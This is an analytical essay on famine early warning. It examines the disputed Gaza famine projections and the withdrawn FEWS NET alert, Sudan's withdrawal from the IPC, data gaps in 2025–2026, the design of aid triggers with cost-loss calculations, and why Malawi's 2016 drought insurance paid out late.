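A forecast of 80% brings so much aid that only 32% of districts have a crisis. Refitting the model to that result lowers the next forecast to 32%, which brings less aid and raises the crisis rate to 61%. Further rounds of refitting give crisis rates of 44%, then 54%, and eventually 50%, where the forecast and the outcome agree. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, but half the districts have a crisis, compared with 32% under the original forecast.

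A calibrated forecast can still be inaccurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can be calibrated to the outcomes its forecasts influence and still have the highest possible performative risk, meaning its average error on those outcomes. Suppose that forecasting a bank run with a given probability made the run happen with that probability. A forecast of 50% would be calibrated but have the largest average error, while forecasts of 0% and 100% would always be right.

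*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* criticises this field for treating the effects of forecasts as a technical problem, and argues that institutions should keep responding to those effects instead of seeking an equilibrium. This seems right for hunger warnings, since they aim to reduce crises. An agency would do better to keep the conditional forecast of 80%, although it could not test that forecast in the districts it helped.

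### The famine projected in northern Gaza

On 18 March 2024, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) projected that Famine would begin by the end of May in the two northern governorates of the Gaza Strip, where about 300,000 people lived. UK Lawyers for Israel (2024), an advocacy group that disputes the famine reports, records that FEWS NET published a similar projection the same day. Israel rejected the committee's analysis and questioned its methods and sources, according to the BBC's *'High risk' of famine in Gaza persists, new UN-backed report says*.

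The committee had strong evidence of hunger. Food entering the north in January and February covered at most 10–15% of the calories people needed. In a telephone survey, nearly 85% of households reported very severe hunger, though only 104 households in the north took part.

The evidence on malnutrition was more limited. Health workers had measured the upper arms of children aged 6 to 23 months, and only in one of the two governorates. The committee adjusted the results to cover children up to five and extended the rising trend into March. It had no reliable rate for deaths from causes other than violence, and it thought deaths had probably not yet reached the Famine threshold.

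The committee wrote that Famine was imminent "unless there is an immediate cessation of hostilities and full access". It also concluded that Famine would follow if the situation did not change. These two conditions differ, which matters when judging the projection.

On 25 June, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) reported that the available evidence did not indicate Famine was occurring. It explained that more food had entered the north than the March projection had assumed. The table combines figures from its two reports with FEWS NET's estimates of food aid, which the committee discussed in its *Review of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) IPC-Compatible Analysis* (2024).

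| Northern Gaza, 2024 | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie needs covered by food aid | 9% | 34–36% | 59–63% | – |
| Households that received aid | under 10% | about 30% | over 60% | over 80% |
| Households with very severe hunger | about 85% (survey ended in February) | – | – | 14% |
| Acutely malnourished children, by arm measurement | 12.4–16.5% | – | – | 1% |

The north was still in Emergency in May, with an estimated 20% of households in Catastrophe, and the committee warned of a high risk of Famine throughout the Strip.

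### Was the projection wrong, or did food prevent the famine?

In early June, the committee did not endorse a FEWS NET analysis that found Famine in April, deciding only that it could not determine whether Famine had occurred that month. Critics nonetheless concluded that the warning had been wrong. *Expert Panel Rejects Claims of Famine in Northern Gaza* (2024), from the Washington think tank FDD, contrasted the March projection with the committee's decision.

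A better argument against the projection is that the warning, taken literally, overstated how much would have to change to prevent Famine. The committee had said that only a ceasefire and full access would prevent it. Neither happened, yet the committee found no evidence of Famine in May or June.

Its starting point may also have been too pessimistic. Measured child malnutrition fell from at least 12% in February to 1% in May, a drop so steep that one of the figures was probably unrepresentative. If the February figure was too high, the committee extended a trend that exaggerated the danger. The May figure is doubtful too, because health workers screened children near four centres that also distributed high-energy biscuits, and may have measured the same children repeatedly.

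There is also substantial evidence that food changed the outcome. Deliveries rose, more households received aid, some prices fell, and severe hunger became much less common. The March projection depended on food remaining scarce, which it did not. The experts who offered this explanation had an interest in it because they were reviewing their own projection, but FEWS NET also found that food aid had increased several times over.

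Even if food prevented Famine, the warning may not have caused the increase in deliveries. Before the projection, airdrops had begun on 26 February, and on 7 March the United States had announced a plan for a pier. FDD writes that the projection led the UN and aid groups to warn of thousands of deaths, which shows that it attracted attention but not that it led to the opening of a crossing. The projection was self-defeating only if it helped cause the increase. If deliveries would have risen anyway, the committee failed to foresee a change in supply, much as FEWS NET failed to foresee the increase in aid to Somalia in 2019.

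Famine may also have occurred briefly in April without being confirmed. Researchers warn in Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* that systems which rely on death rates are likely to miss famines in war zones, where such data are scarce. A telephone survey provides some evidence against a missed famine in Gaza. It recorded 42 deaths from all causes among 5,707 people, or 0.55 per 10,000 a day, well below the Famine threshold of 2.

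However, the survey covered deaths since 1 January and included many households outside the north. A rate of 2 in the north and about 0.3 elsewhere would give the same average. The committee was reasonably certain that deaths had stayed below the threshold in May and early June, but the average can't rule out a short peak before then.

### What evidence could settle it?

Analysts could repeat the March analysis using the food that actually arrived. If the same reasoning then led to Emergency, the main error was the assumption about supplies. If it still led to Famine, the reasoning was too pessimistic. FEWS NET's April analysis was a rough version of this test, since its analysts knew that aid had increased and still concluded Famine. But they left out commercial food and supplies for bakeries. The Famine Review Committee estimated that including these would raise the share of calorie needs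 covered in April from 59–63% to 75–109%, or as much as 157% on its highest estimate.

These percentages depend on how many people were in the north. If the population had been 200,000 instead of 300,000, the same food would have met a 50% larger share of their needs. This kind of population figure was also at issue in the dispute over a Gaza alert that FEWS NET withdrew in December 2024. The percentages also measure the food available, not what the poorest households could reach or afford.

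A survey of deaths could distinguish the explanations better. Interviewers would ask a representative sample of families from the north when each relative died and from what cause. If deaths from hunger and disease rose until March and then fell as food arrived, supplies probably prevented a famine. If deaths never rose, the committee probably overestimated the danger from the start. If they passed the threshold in April, the projection came true. Comparing neighbourhoods that received food early with those that received it late would help separate the effect of food from the effects of other changes. The committee asked for access to conduct field surveys in June 2024.

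Only evidence about why officials opened crossings and approved shipments could show whether the warning led to the food deliveries. On the evidence so far, the projection was probably wrong about what would happen, but nobody has tested whether Famine would have followed if deliveries had stayed at February's level.

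## What happens when data disappear or governments object?

Data on hunger tend to disappear where hunger is worst, because the wars and blockades that cause hunger also keep surveyors away. Forecasters who fill the gaps with data from calmer places will usually underestimate the danger. The gaps widened in 2025 and 2026, when aid cuts ended many surveys and the US government twice halted reporting by FEWS NET, first everywhere and later on three countries. Israel and Sudan rejected findings of famine, arguing that the evidence was unreliable.

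### Why missing data make a forecast too calm

Surveyors may lack the access, funding or permission to collect data. Access was the obstacle in the North Gaza governorate in November 2024. FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza* (2024) estimated that a near-total blockade had cut off 75,000–95,000 people from food supplies for at least 40 days, and stated that collecting data there was "no longer feasible". Governments may refuse permission because they can lose investment if famine is found, as NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) notes. Officials can make such a finding less likely by restricting where surveyors work.

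Suppose that 300 of 1,000 districts are in crisis. Surveyors reach half of those 300, but 90% of the other 700.

| Districts | In crisis | Not in crisis | Share in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 150 | 630 | 19% |
| Not surveyed | 150 | 70 | 68% |
| All | 300 | 700 | 30% |

A forecaster who assumes that the unsurveyed districts are like the surveyed ones will expect about 42 of the unsurveyed districts to be in crisis, when the true number is 150. The forecaster will then estimate that about 192 of all 1,000 districts are in crisis, instead of 300.

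A model can do better by comparing each unsurveyed district with surveyed ones that have similar inputs, *x*. If a district has had heavy fighting, the model can apply the crisis rate found in other districts with heavy fighting. This works if

*P*(crisis | *x*, not surveyed) = *P*(crisis | *x*, surveyed)

Predictions for districts without a survey are reliable only if those districts are no more likely to be in crisis than surveyed districts with the same inputs. This is often false in a war. Surveyors and food traders use the same open roads, so a district that surveyors can't reach may also be short of food. The inputs may not reflect this, since two districts can have the same number of recorded battles even though only one is under siege.

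Missing data can also help predict a crisis. When fighting closes a market, its price series stops, and a model built from decision trees can learn that a missing price often precedes a crisis. Aid cuts weaken that signal, because a series may now stop for lack of funding even if nothing else in the district has changed. This is another case of concept shift, since the same input (a missing price) no longer indicates the same risk.

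### What disappeared in 2025 and 2026

FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, when the US government paused foreign aid, and did not return until June. FEWS NET (2025) called this a "brief pause", but it covered two of the year's three main assessment rounds. The October 2024 outlook had projected conditions up to May 2025. Without the February and June assessments, researchers could not check those projections in the usual way, and model builders lost two rounds of outcomes to train on.

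The service recovered slowly. FEWS NET's June *Global Food Security Update* (2025) described general trends but gave no phases for areas within countries and no new estimates of how many people needed aid. More than six months later, FEWS NET's *Global* page listed new briefs for January 2026 beside a map from the October 2024 round. The page carried a notice that the map was old, but anyone who copied the map alone would have been using projections that had expired in May 2025.

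Other sources shrank as well:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World Food Programme survey interviews | 1.1 million | 800,000 |
| Interviews by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | about 170,000 | 118,000 |
| Countries and territories with usable hunger data | 53 | 47 |
| Population covered by those data | about 1.3 billion | about 1.16 billion |

FAO and WFP (2026) selected 65 countries and territories for the *2026 Global Report on Food Crises* but found usable data for only 47, the fewest in ten years. They attribute the 18 gaps to difficulty getting permission to collect or share data, a lack of money and the low priority given to the work.

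Agencies surveyed less often, covered fewer people and stopped reporting separately on some displaced groups. Coverage of the population fell by about 40% in Zambia between 2025 and 2026, and by 10% in Nigeria, and there are no 2026 data for refugees in Chad. If the World Food Programme had instead cut its interviews evenly, the damage would have been modest, because the margin of error grows with the square root of the reduction. A margin of 8.5 percentage points would have risen to about 10.

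The missing groups are probably hungrier than average. They include the populations of eight countries, among them Ethiopia and Burkina Faso, and ten displaced populations, such as those in Algeria and Iran. In the 17 countries where analysts could compare displaced people with residents, the displaced people were in worse condition.

The gaps also distorted the best-known global figure, the number of people in Phase 3 or worse. It fell from 296 million in 2024 to 266 million in 2025, but five of the countries and groups that dropped out of the count had accounted for more than 27 million people in 2024. If their situation stayed the same, the comparable figure for 2025 would be at least 293 million. The share of the covered population in Phase 3 or worse rose slightly, from 22.7% to 22.9%.

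An estimate must rest on consensus to be included in the total. This guards against unreliable figures, but it may also let a government keep its country out by refusing to agree, even if someone has measured the hunger there. Switching sources can also change the figures. Uganda's count rose by 3.3 million people when it moved from FEWS NET's figures to the IPC's, according to World Hunger Education Service's *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026). A jump like that could set off an automatic trigger.

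Sudan has one of the largest data gaps. FSNWG (2026), a working group on food security in East and Central Africa, reports that the 2026 analysis covered only 56 of the country's 195 localities, home to 8.3 million of its 47.5 million people. It warns that the regional total of people facing hunger is therefore probably too low. Earlier analyses covered the whole country, so a model that treated the smaller total as a fall in hunger would be badly wrong.

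### Can models fill the gaps?

The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) argues that better algorithms cannot replace missing evidence. Its lead author, Bo Andree, also led the work on the bank's 2020 random forest model for predicting food crises. The paper examines the World Food Security Outlook, the bank's own forecast, which combines economic projections, older development data and recent monitoring of hunger. Only one of FEWS NET's three annual rounds was available for the 2025 estimate. In six out of ten low- and middle-income economies, the latest poverty survey was more than five years old.

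The Outlook can still produce a number for every country by estimating the missing values. Where official inflation figures are unavailable, it can use a series of food prices that is partly modelled. The forecast then looks complete, even though some of its inputs are another model's estimates. Andree and colleagues write that no algorithm can resolve "basic uncertainty about whether conditions are changing". A model can estimate what usually follows from certain conditions, but checking whether it did requires observation.

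They overstate the gap in one place, writing that "nearly one in three" people in crisis-affected areas were outside official monitoring. By their own estimate, about 44 million of the 335 million people in those areas, or roughly one in eight, lived in countries without eligible data. The "nearly one in three" figure is close to the share of countries and territories without usable data (18 of 65), so they may have mistaken that share for a share of people.

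Models can still help when some data keep arriving. Satellites can measure rainfall over a district that surveyors can't enter, and traders or journalists may still report from it. Some of the models that Machefer and colleagues tested performed fairly well without a recent assessment, though the researchers could check this only where later assessments existed.

The Somalia National Bureau of Statistics' *Biannual update on food and nutrition security crisis risks December 2025* (2025) used a statistical model to identify districts at risk and estimated that 1.7 million people lived in areas at risk of Emergency or worse. By June 2026 the estimate had risen to 3.9 million (Somalia National Bureau of Statistics, 2026). Both figures count people living in at-risk areas, not people who are hungry. The increase shows that the monitor responded as the drought continued, but not how accurate it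 was. The World Bank reports that this monitoring supported the first use of Somalia's national preparedness plan in February 2026, which released $50 million for an early response.

The Somali monitor depends on recent data, so its success is consistent with Andree and colleagues' findings. It suggests that models are best used to get more information from the surveys that remain. A few well-placed surveys can then be very valuable. In the example above, suppose an agency negotiated access to 22 of the 220 unsurveyed districts, chosen at random. It would expect to find about 15 in crisis. Even with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, that would show that the assumed rate of 19% was far too low. Another 22 surveys in easily reached districts would not show this.

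Such surveys need skilled staff, but some networks of interviewers that took years to build have disbanded, and by early 2026 the UN's refugee and migration agencies had each cut their data staff by about 40%. In the March 2026 round of the Cadre Harmonisé, only two of 18 countries could collect their own data to support the analysis.

### The North Gaza alert of December 2024

On 23 December 2024, FEWS NET warned that Famine was developing in the North Gaza governorate. It expected Famine-level death rates between January and March unless Israel changed its policy on food deliveries. The next day, the US ambassador to Israel, Jacob Lew, publicly called the alert inaccurate and irresponsible. FEWS NET took the alert down that night at the request of its funder, the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

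The dispute was mainly about how many civilians remained in the governorate. According to Jewish Insider's *USAID-backed report about famine in Gaza taken down after criticism* (2024), FEWS NET estimated 65,000–75,000, while Lew put the number at 7,000–15,000. USAID said it had seen the alert before publication and had asked for newer population figures and a clear account of how the uncertainty affected the conclusion. It also objected that FEWS NET had published without waiting for further review. USAID said it raised these concerns before Lew spoke.

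FEWS NET had stated in the alert that its conclusion would hold even if only 10,000 people remained, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aid Groups Express Concern as US Says it Pushed Retraction* (2024) reports. The arithmetic shows what it meant. The Famine threshold is two deaths a day per 10,000 people, so

10,000 people × 2 / 10,000 = 2 deaths a day

75,000 people × 2 / 10,000 = 15 deaths a day

FEWS NET projected this same range, 2 to 15 deaths a day. A smaller population would mean fewer deaths but not necessarily a lower death rate, and the classification depends on the rate.

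Lew's objection was still relevant because the same delivery of food gives each person seven times as much if 10,000 people share it instead of 70,000. Aid groups said only about a dozen trucks of food and water had got through since roughly October, so an error in the population would greatly change the estimated supply per person. Lew's range also went down to 7,000, below the lowest number FEWS NET had vouched for.

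The dispute over population was a good reason to publish a correction showing the result for each estimate, but a weaker reason to remove the warning, because both sides agreed that thousands of civilians remained in an area where very little food was arriving. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, accused the Biden administration of letting politics interfere. Scott Paul of Oxfam America took no position on the data but criticised Lew for using political power against an expert agency. Israel's foreign ministry accused FEWS NET of spreading lies.

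USAID's technical objections may have been sincere, but the agency was also part of a government that was arming Israel and trying to defend its record on aid. An outside reader could not tell whether technical or political concerns had decided the matter. Later events did not settle who was right, because a ceasefire began on 19 January 2025 and FEWS NET went offline the same month.

### Sudan's withdrawal from the IPC

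Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in a letter dated the same day as the North Gaza alert. The IPC was about to report that famine had spread in Sudan. The agriculture minister accused the IPC of producing unreliable reports that undermined the country's sovereignty and dignity. In the letter, the government objected that the coming analysis lacked up-to-date data on malnutrition and on the harvest, which it considered successful. It also questioned whether the IPC could collect reliable data in territory held by the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group at war with the army.

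The concern about data was reasonable, since the war had made large areas almost inaccessible. But poor access was not evidence that people there had enough to eat, and a good harvest in one region did not mean that food reached a besieged camp in another. The government was also a party to the war and controlled many of the permits that aid agencies needed.

The IPC published its analysis on 24 December despite Sudan's withdrawal. Its Famine Review Committee found Famine in five areas, including the Zamzam displacement camp in Darfur, and projected that it would spread to five more. The withdrawal made a national consensus harder to reach, because the government normally hosts the working group and helps collect the evidence. Its effect on the 2026 analysis is hard to isolate, because the war alone could explain why that analysis covered so few localities.

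NPR reports that Colin Thomas-Jensen, a former national security adviser at USAID, says FEWS NET's data helped officials choose which towns and counties in Sudan's Nuba Mountains should receive airdrops of food in 2024. Officials could not have made that choice from a national total.

### The Gaza famine classification of August 2025

The IPC classified Famine in Gaza for the first time on 22 August 2025, after the disputed projection of March 2024 and the withdrawn alert that December. The classification covered Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, and the IPC projected that Famine would spread to two more governorates by the end of September. The Famine Review Committee had to infer the death rate, so it approved the classification "with reasonable evidence".

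Israel denied there was a famine. It said the analysis relied on partial data originating with Hamas and ignored a recent increase in aid. It also accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% and disregarding the death rate. Israel asked the IPC to retract the report and threatened to approach its donors.

The accusation about the threshold confuses two measurements. The 30% threshold applies when health workers compare children's weight with their height. When they measure only the upper arm, the IPC uses 15%, because the arm measurement usually identifies fewer children as malnourished. The IPC replied that the 15% threshold was an established standard. In early July, about 16% of the children screened in Gaza City were malnourished by the arm measurement, slightly above that threshold.

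Israel's point about deaths was stronger. In a governorate of about a million people, the famine threshold would be roughly 200 deaths a day from hunger or from malnutrition combined with disease. Gaza's health ministry had recorded fewer than 300 deaths from malnutrition in the whole Strip since the war began. Because the health system had largely collapsed and hospitals miss people who die at home, the committee inferred that far more people were dying than were recorded. This is plausible, but the actual death rate would have to be many times the recorded rate to reach the threshold.

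A representative survey of deaths could have tested the IPC's famine classification for Gaza. Israel, which objected to the weak evidence, controlled access to the territory and could have helped to collect better data. The IPC did not withdraw the classification. FAO and WFP list confirmed famines in parts of Gaza and Sudan in 2025, the first time since IPC reporting began that two countries or territories had famines in the same year. After a ceasefire in October 2025 allowed more food in, the IPC reported in December that no part of Gaza was still in Famine.

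### FEWS NET's 2026 pause on three countries

In August 2026, readers noticed that FEWS NET had stopped reporting on Somalia. It had already stopped reporting on Gaza, according to NPR. On a flight to Somalia, Jeremy Konyndyk, the president of Refugees International and a former senior USAID official, looked for the latest analysis of the country and found nothing since June. A FEWS NET brief of 14 August on expected aid needs also left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen.

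The omission was large. Earlier in the year, FEWS NET (2026) had expected 115–125 million people to need food aid in the countries where it had staff. Yemen accounted for more than 10% of them and Afghanistan for 5–10%, so leaving out these two countries alone would remove at least 17 million people from the total. In June, FEWS NET had also warned about the possible effects of extreme flooding in Somalia in *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026).

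The State Department, which had taken over FEWS NET from USAID, said that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost-efficiency. Hunger was severe in all three countries, so need can't explain this pause, though cost or access might. Konyndyk suspected that the United States had cut aid to all three and didn't want continued reporting to document the consequences. Nobody has produced direct evidence of that motive, but the department accepted that political choices affect which crises FEWS NET covers when it listed "policy priorities" among its reasons.

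Former officials and organisations including the Rockefeller Foundation protested, and on 31 August the department told NPR that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. It is unclear whether it did.

Other monitors continued to cover Somalia. FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026) kept Somalia and Yemen among the places of highest concern. In September, IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) reported a new risk of Famine if El Niño brought severe flooding. By November the flooding had not happened, and the IPC removed the warning for displaced people around the city of Baidoa, though they remained in Emergency. The update used food, nutrition, death and displacement data collected since August. Without new data, aid agencies would have had to keep acting on the September warning or guess that the danger had passed.

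### Would an automated forecast resist pressure?

An automated forecast has a clear advantage in such disputes because its developers can publish the code and rules before anyone knows the result, so an official who dislikes a warning can't quietly persuade them to soften it. They can also rerun it quickly with different figures. In the North Gaza case, they could have published the results for 7,000, 15,000 and 75,000 people within an hour to show whether the population estimate mattered.

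But the dispute would then be about the model's inputs. A model of hunger in North Gaza would still have needed a population estimate, and USAID could have demanded a different one. A government can also withhold prices, refuse permission for surveys or publish misleading figures. Models depend heavily on the institutions that came under pressure. Machefer and colleagues trained theirs on classifications from FEWS NET and the IPC, and much of the satellite data that such models use comes from US government agencies.

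A funder can stop a model as easily as a team of analysts, and the loss may be harder to notice with a model. When FEWS NET stopped covering Somalia, the country appeared as a grey outline on its map, which is how Konyndyk noticed. A model that fills in missing inputs would have kept colouring the map, and the forecast might have looked normal for months while its data grew older. Developers can prevent this by showing the age of each district's data and leaving the district blank when the data are too old.

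The IPC's analysts published their findings on Sudan and Gaza despite objections from the governments concerned, while FEWS NET withdrew an alert and later suspended coverage of whole countries. Both rely on human judgement, so automation can't explain the difference. Ownership probably explains at least part of it, since many agencies and donors support the IPC, while one government pays for FEWS NET. Even so, the dismantling of USAID also crippled the IPC's ability to gather data, according to Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* (2025). An automated system with a single funder would be as vulnerable as FEWS NET, unless other organisations held copies of its code and data and could afford to keep it running.

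## What goes wrong between a warning and the release of aid?

Help can arrive too late even when a warning is accurate. Before the Somali famine of 2011, donors had 11 months of warnings and mostly waited. Agencies and governments have since tied some funding to preset triggers, so that officials don't have to decide in the middle of a crisis. But a wrong assumption in a trigger can block the money, as one did in Malawi in 2016, and even money that arrives promptly can take months to reach people as food or cash.

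### Unheeded warnings in Somalia

The United Nations declared famine in southern Somalia in July 2011. FEWS NET and a UN-run food security unit had been warning of a crisis for 11 months, and in March they warned specifically of famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). About 258,000 people died, roughly half of them before the declaration. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, argues that earlier aid could have protected people's livelihoods and prevented starvation, but that the humanitarian system "remained dormant" while the warnings accumulated.

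FEWS NET blamed a lack of incentives to act early. Officials have to account for money spent on a false alarm, but if they wait for a famine declaration, they can cite it to justify the spending. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* lists five conditions for a timely response that donors and agencies failed to meet: presence on the ground, access to the people in need, enough funding, the capacity to deliver aid and legal protection for aid work. A better forecast would not have fixed any of these problems, which included anti-terrorism laws that restricted aid.

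When drought returned to Somalia in 2017, donors increased aid without waiting for a famine declaration and left more decisions to staff in the field. There was no famine that year. The faster response probably helped, though the droughts may also have differed in severity and in how many people aid workers could reach. The new approach depended on the officials in charge. By late 2022, during another long drought, aid groups were again complaining that donors had failed to act on more than a year of warnings.

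### A trigger with two conditions

A trigger replaces that discretion with an agreement made in advance. In 2024, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies approved a drought protocol for Somalia that releases aid only when two conditions are met. Seyffer and colleagues describe the protocol, which their institute in Heidelberg helped develop.

The first condition is a forecast of severe drought, measured by the 12-month Standardized Precipitation Index. The index shows how many standard deviations rainfall over 12 months is from normal. A value of −1 or lower occurs in about one year in six. The second condition uses FEWS NET's projections, weighted by population so that a nearly empty area has little effect. A simple weighted measure would be the average phase across the population. If 70% of people live in areas projected to be in Phase 3 and 30% in Phase 4,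 the average is 3.3.

Anticipation Hub explains that the designers wanted to release aid when a drought was likely to harm people, not whenever the rains were poor. Requiring both conditions should also reduce false alarms, at the cost of missing more crises. Suppose that each condition alone holds before 80% of drought crises and in 20% of other cases, and that their errors are independent. In 100 cases, 20 of them crises, the results would be roughly:

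| | One condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Crises flagged | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| False alarms | 16 | 3 |
| Precision | 50% | 80% |

The real difference would be smaller, because FEWS NET's analysts also use rainfall forecasts. If a forecast wrongly predicts drought, both conditions may be met when neither should be.

In Ethiopia, the UN's humanitarian office releases aid only if projected hunger passes a threshold and drought is one of its causes. In Zimbabwe, the Red Cross first checks forecasts of El Niño and its opposite, La Niña, and releases the food-related aid in its plan only if FEWS NET then projects Phase 4. Money reserved for drought in this way is unavailable if war or high prices, rather than drought, cause the hunger.

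Projected phases already account for expected aid, so a trigger may not activate for a district that would be in Phase 4 without rations. If a donor then cancels the rations, the district gets neither them nor the aid the trigger would have released. Designers can avoid this by using FEWS NET's markings for areas that would be worse off without aid.

### How certain should a forecast be?

*A dangerous delay*, a briefing on the 2011 drought, urged agencies to act on early warnings without waiting for certainty. The cost-loss rule, which has the same form as Mueller and Rauh's calculation for conflict prevention, gives a way to decide how much certainty is enough. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would prevent if the crisis came, and *p* the probability of the crisis. Acting is worthwhile if

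*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose sending cash and animal feed to a district costs $1 million, and prevents $4 million of losses if a drought crisis follows and none otherwise. The agency should then act whenever the probability of a crisis is above 25%. A trigger with a precision of 50% easily passes this test, since each release costs $1 million and prevents an average of $2 million in losses.

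The same rule can help choose between triggers. In the example above, adding the second condition removes 16 alarms, of which only about three were correct. Their precision of 20% is below the threshold, so they weren't worth acting on and the stricter trigger is better. If early aid prevented $8 million of losses instead of $4 million, the threshold would fall to 12.5% and the looser trigger would be better, despite its many false alarms.

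A limited fund has to be more selective. With $10 million and a precision of one half, an agency can act ten times but will reach only about five real crises. At a precision of 80%, it would reach eight. The agency could also keep its money until a crisis is visible, so that it never spends on a false alarm. Suppose that $1 million of late aid prevents $2.5 million of losses. The expected gains, in millions of dollars, are

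acting early: 4*p* − 1

waiting: (2.5 − 1) × *p* = 1.5*p*

Acting early is better only if *p* is above 40%. If late aid prevented $3 million of losses, the threshold would be 50%, and an agency whose trigger was right half the time would gain nothing by acting early. The case for acting on an uncertain forecast therefore depends on how much more early aid achieves than late aid.

Designers have to estimate the probability from past precision, which was below one half for projections of Phase 4 in Somalia. Acting on such projections could pass the simple test but fail the stricter one. However, aid released on a mistaken projection of Phase 4 is rarely a complete waste, because families in Phase 3 also need help. *L* is even harder to estimate, because it should include deaths and lasting harm to children, and putting a figure on these involves a moral judgement.

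### Why Malawi's drought insurance did not pay

African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency that the African Union founded in 2012, has an affiliated company that sells drought insurance to governments. The insurer doesn't measure a country's losses. It pays according to a model called Africa RiskView, which works in four steps:

1. It estimates rainfall from satellite data.
2. It calculates how far the rain met the water needs of a chosen crop.
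3. It combines any shortfall with data on poverty and livelihoods to estimate how many people the drought has affected.
4. It estimates the cost of helping them.

If that cost is above an agreed threshold at the end of the season, the insurer pays. Experts in each country choose the crop and other settings with ARC's help.

Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015/16 season for about $4.7 million. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), the policy would pay if drought affected more than 1.39 million people, at a response cost of over $58.58 million. Malawi would receive a share of the cost above that threshold, up to $30 million. Reeves wrote for ActionAid, a charity that opposes this kind of insurance, but e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which the British government commissioned, gives a similar account of what followed.

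| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Middle of the season | The model estimates that drought has affected 4 million people |
| April 2016 | After weeks of heavy rain, the estimate falls to 20,594; Malawian officials refuse to sign the end-of-season report, and the president declares an emergency |
| May 2016 | An assessment by the government, UN agencies and charities finds that 6.5 million people will need food aid |
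| August–September 2016 | Researchers survey farmers across the country |
| November 2016 | ARC announces a payout of about $8.1 million |
| January 2017 | Malawi receives the money |

African Risk Capacity (2016) traced the failure to the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120–140 days to mature. Many had switched to a variety that takes about 90 days, and a three-week dry spell struck while it was flowering. In the model, the heavy rain that followed could still meet much of the slower maize's water needs, but it came too late for the faster variety.

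ARC changed the crop in the model, and the estimate rose from about 20,000 people to 2 million. It then issued an amended policy, under which Malawi qualified for a payout. It found no fault with the rainfall data, which agreed with ground measurements.

This was concept shift, since the same rainfall led to a different harvest once farmers had changed their seed. According to Reeves, ARC suggested in an interim analysis that the mistake may have come from fitting the model to past droughts. A setting that reproduced those droughts well could be wrong for current farming. The information needed to correct it was probably available. The government expected an El Niño year, had advised farmers to plant fast-maturing maize and had given such seed to about 1.8 million people.

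The crop assumption may not explain everything. e-Pact reports that a survey of farmers found low yields in both kinds of maize. About half of the farmers said that heat had directly damaged their crops, and the model didn't account for temperature. Reeves adds that in an earlier ARC test, changing the crop raised the estimate, but not by enough to trigger a payout. e-Pact concluded that the crop assumption was probably a significant cause but couldn't confirm that it was the only one. ARC's explanation also suited ARC, because it attributed the failure to a setting that Malawi's experts had helped to choose and protected the model's reputation.

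The corrected estimate of 2 million was still less than a third of the 6.5 million people found to need aid. Some of this gap was to be expected, because the policy covered only that season's drought, while the assessment counted everyone who would be short of food, including people made poorer by earlier floods and high prices. The original estimate also wrongly placed all the affected people in two central districts, but the field assessment found the worst conditions in the south.

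By a rough calculation, a higher estimate would have brought Malawi the maximum payout of $30 million. The threshold implies a response cost of about $42 per person, so the cost for 2 million people would be about $84 million, or $26 million above the threshold. The payout of $8.1 million was nearly a third of that excess. At that rate, Malawi would have received the maximum if the model had estimated about 3.6 million people or more, so the mid-season estimate of 4 million would have been enough.

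The delay made the money even less useful. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May and start distributing food by August. The payment came about eight months late, near the end of the period when people needed aid. It covered 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response and exceeded the premium by only about $3.4 million. e-Pact heard that the government had used the promise of a payout to get other money for cash transfers sooner, but had not yet confirmed this.

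Part of the delay was because ARC had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. The main attraction of insurance that pays on an index is that it avoids long arguments about losses. But when the index was plainly wrong, Malawi had to wait through months of fieldwork and negotiation. A small reserve fund with a fixed deadline for appeals, similar to Reeves's proposal, could have paid something by August while the investigation continued.

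### What changed after Malawi

ARC first asked a World Bank programme to test how sensitive its model was to its settings. GFDRR (2017) describes the method, which changes one input at a time and then several together. Such a test can reveal a dangerous assumption before the season begins. If changing the type of maize in the model moves the estimate from 20,000 people to 2 million, someone should check which type farmers are planting.

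African Risk Capacity said in *Planned Improvements in Quality Assurance and Control to Africa RiskView* (2017) that it would build such tests into the software and go through a checklist of settings with each country. It also planned to bring farmers' groups and seed associations into the national working groups, and to offer policies starting in October, which would give southern and eastern African countries more time to update their settings.

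African Risk Capacity's *Africa RiskView Customisation Review* (2018) also addressed the mistake in Malawi by setting up a committee of outside experts to check whether each country's settings match current farming. The review warns that a model with up-to-date settings may fail to reproduce old droughts, because farmers have since changed what they grow. Governments can reject the committee's advice, but they must explain why, and the insurer sees the advice before it issues a policy.

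Doubts about the model persisted after these changes. e-Pact reports that, after Malawi, ARC also looked into adding temperature and the timing of dry spells. But Hillier, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, found that governments were losing confidence in the drought model and that this was reducing demand for the insurance. Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024), in a report of the same title, examined 16 drought payouts from 2020 to 2023. Four involved "basis risk", the insurers' term for a mismatch between the model's result and the losses on the ground. Those four payments were made 117 to 255 days after the end of the season.

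Malawi left the scheme after 2016 but later returned. In 2022, it received $14.2 million only 38 days after the season ended. It received another $11.2 million in August 2024, after an El Niño drought, as *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million* reports. The insurance can therefore pay Malawi promptly when the model detects a drought.

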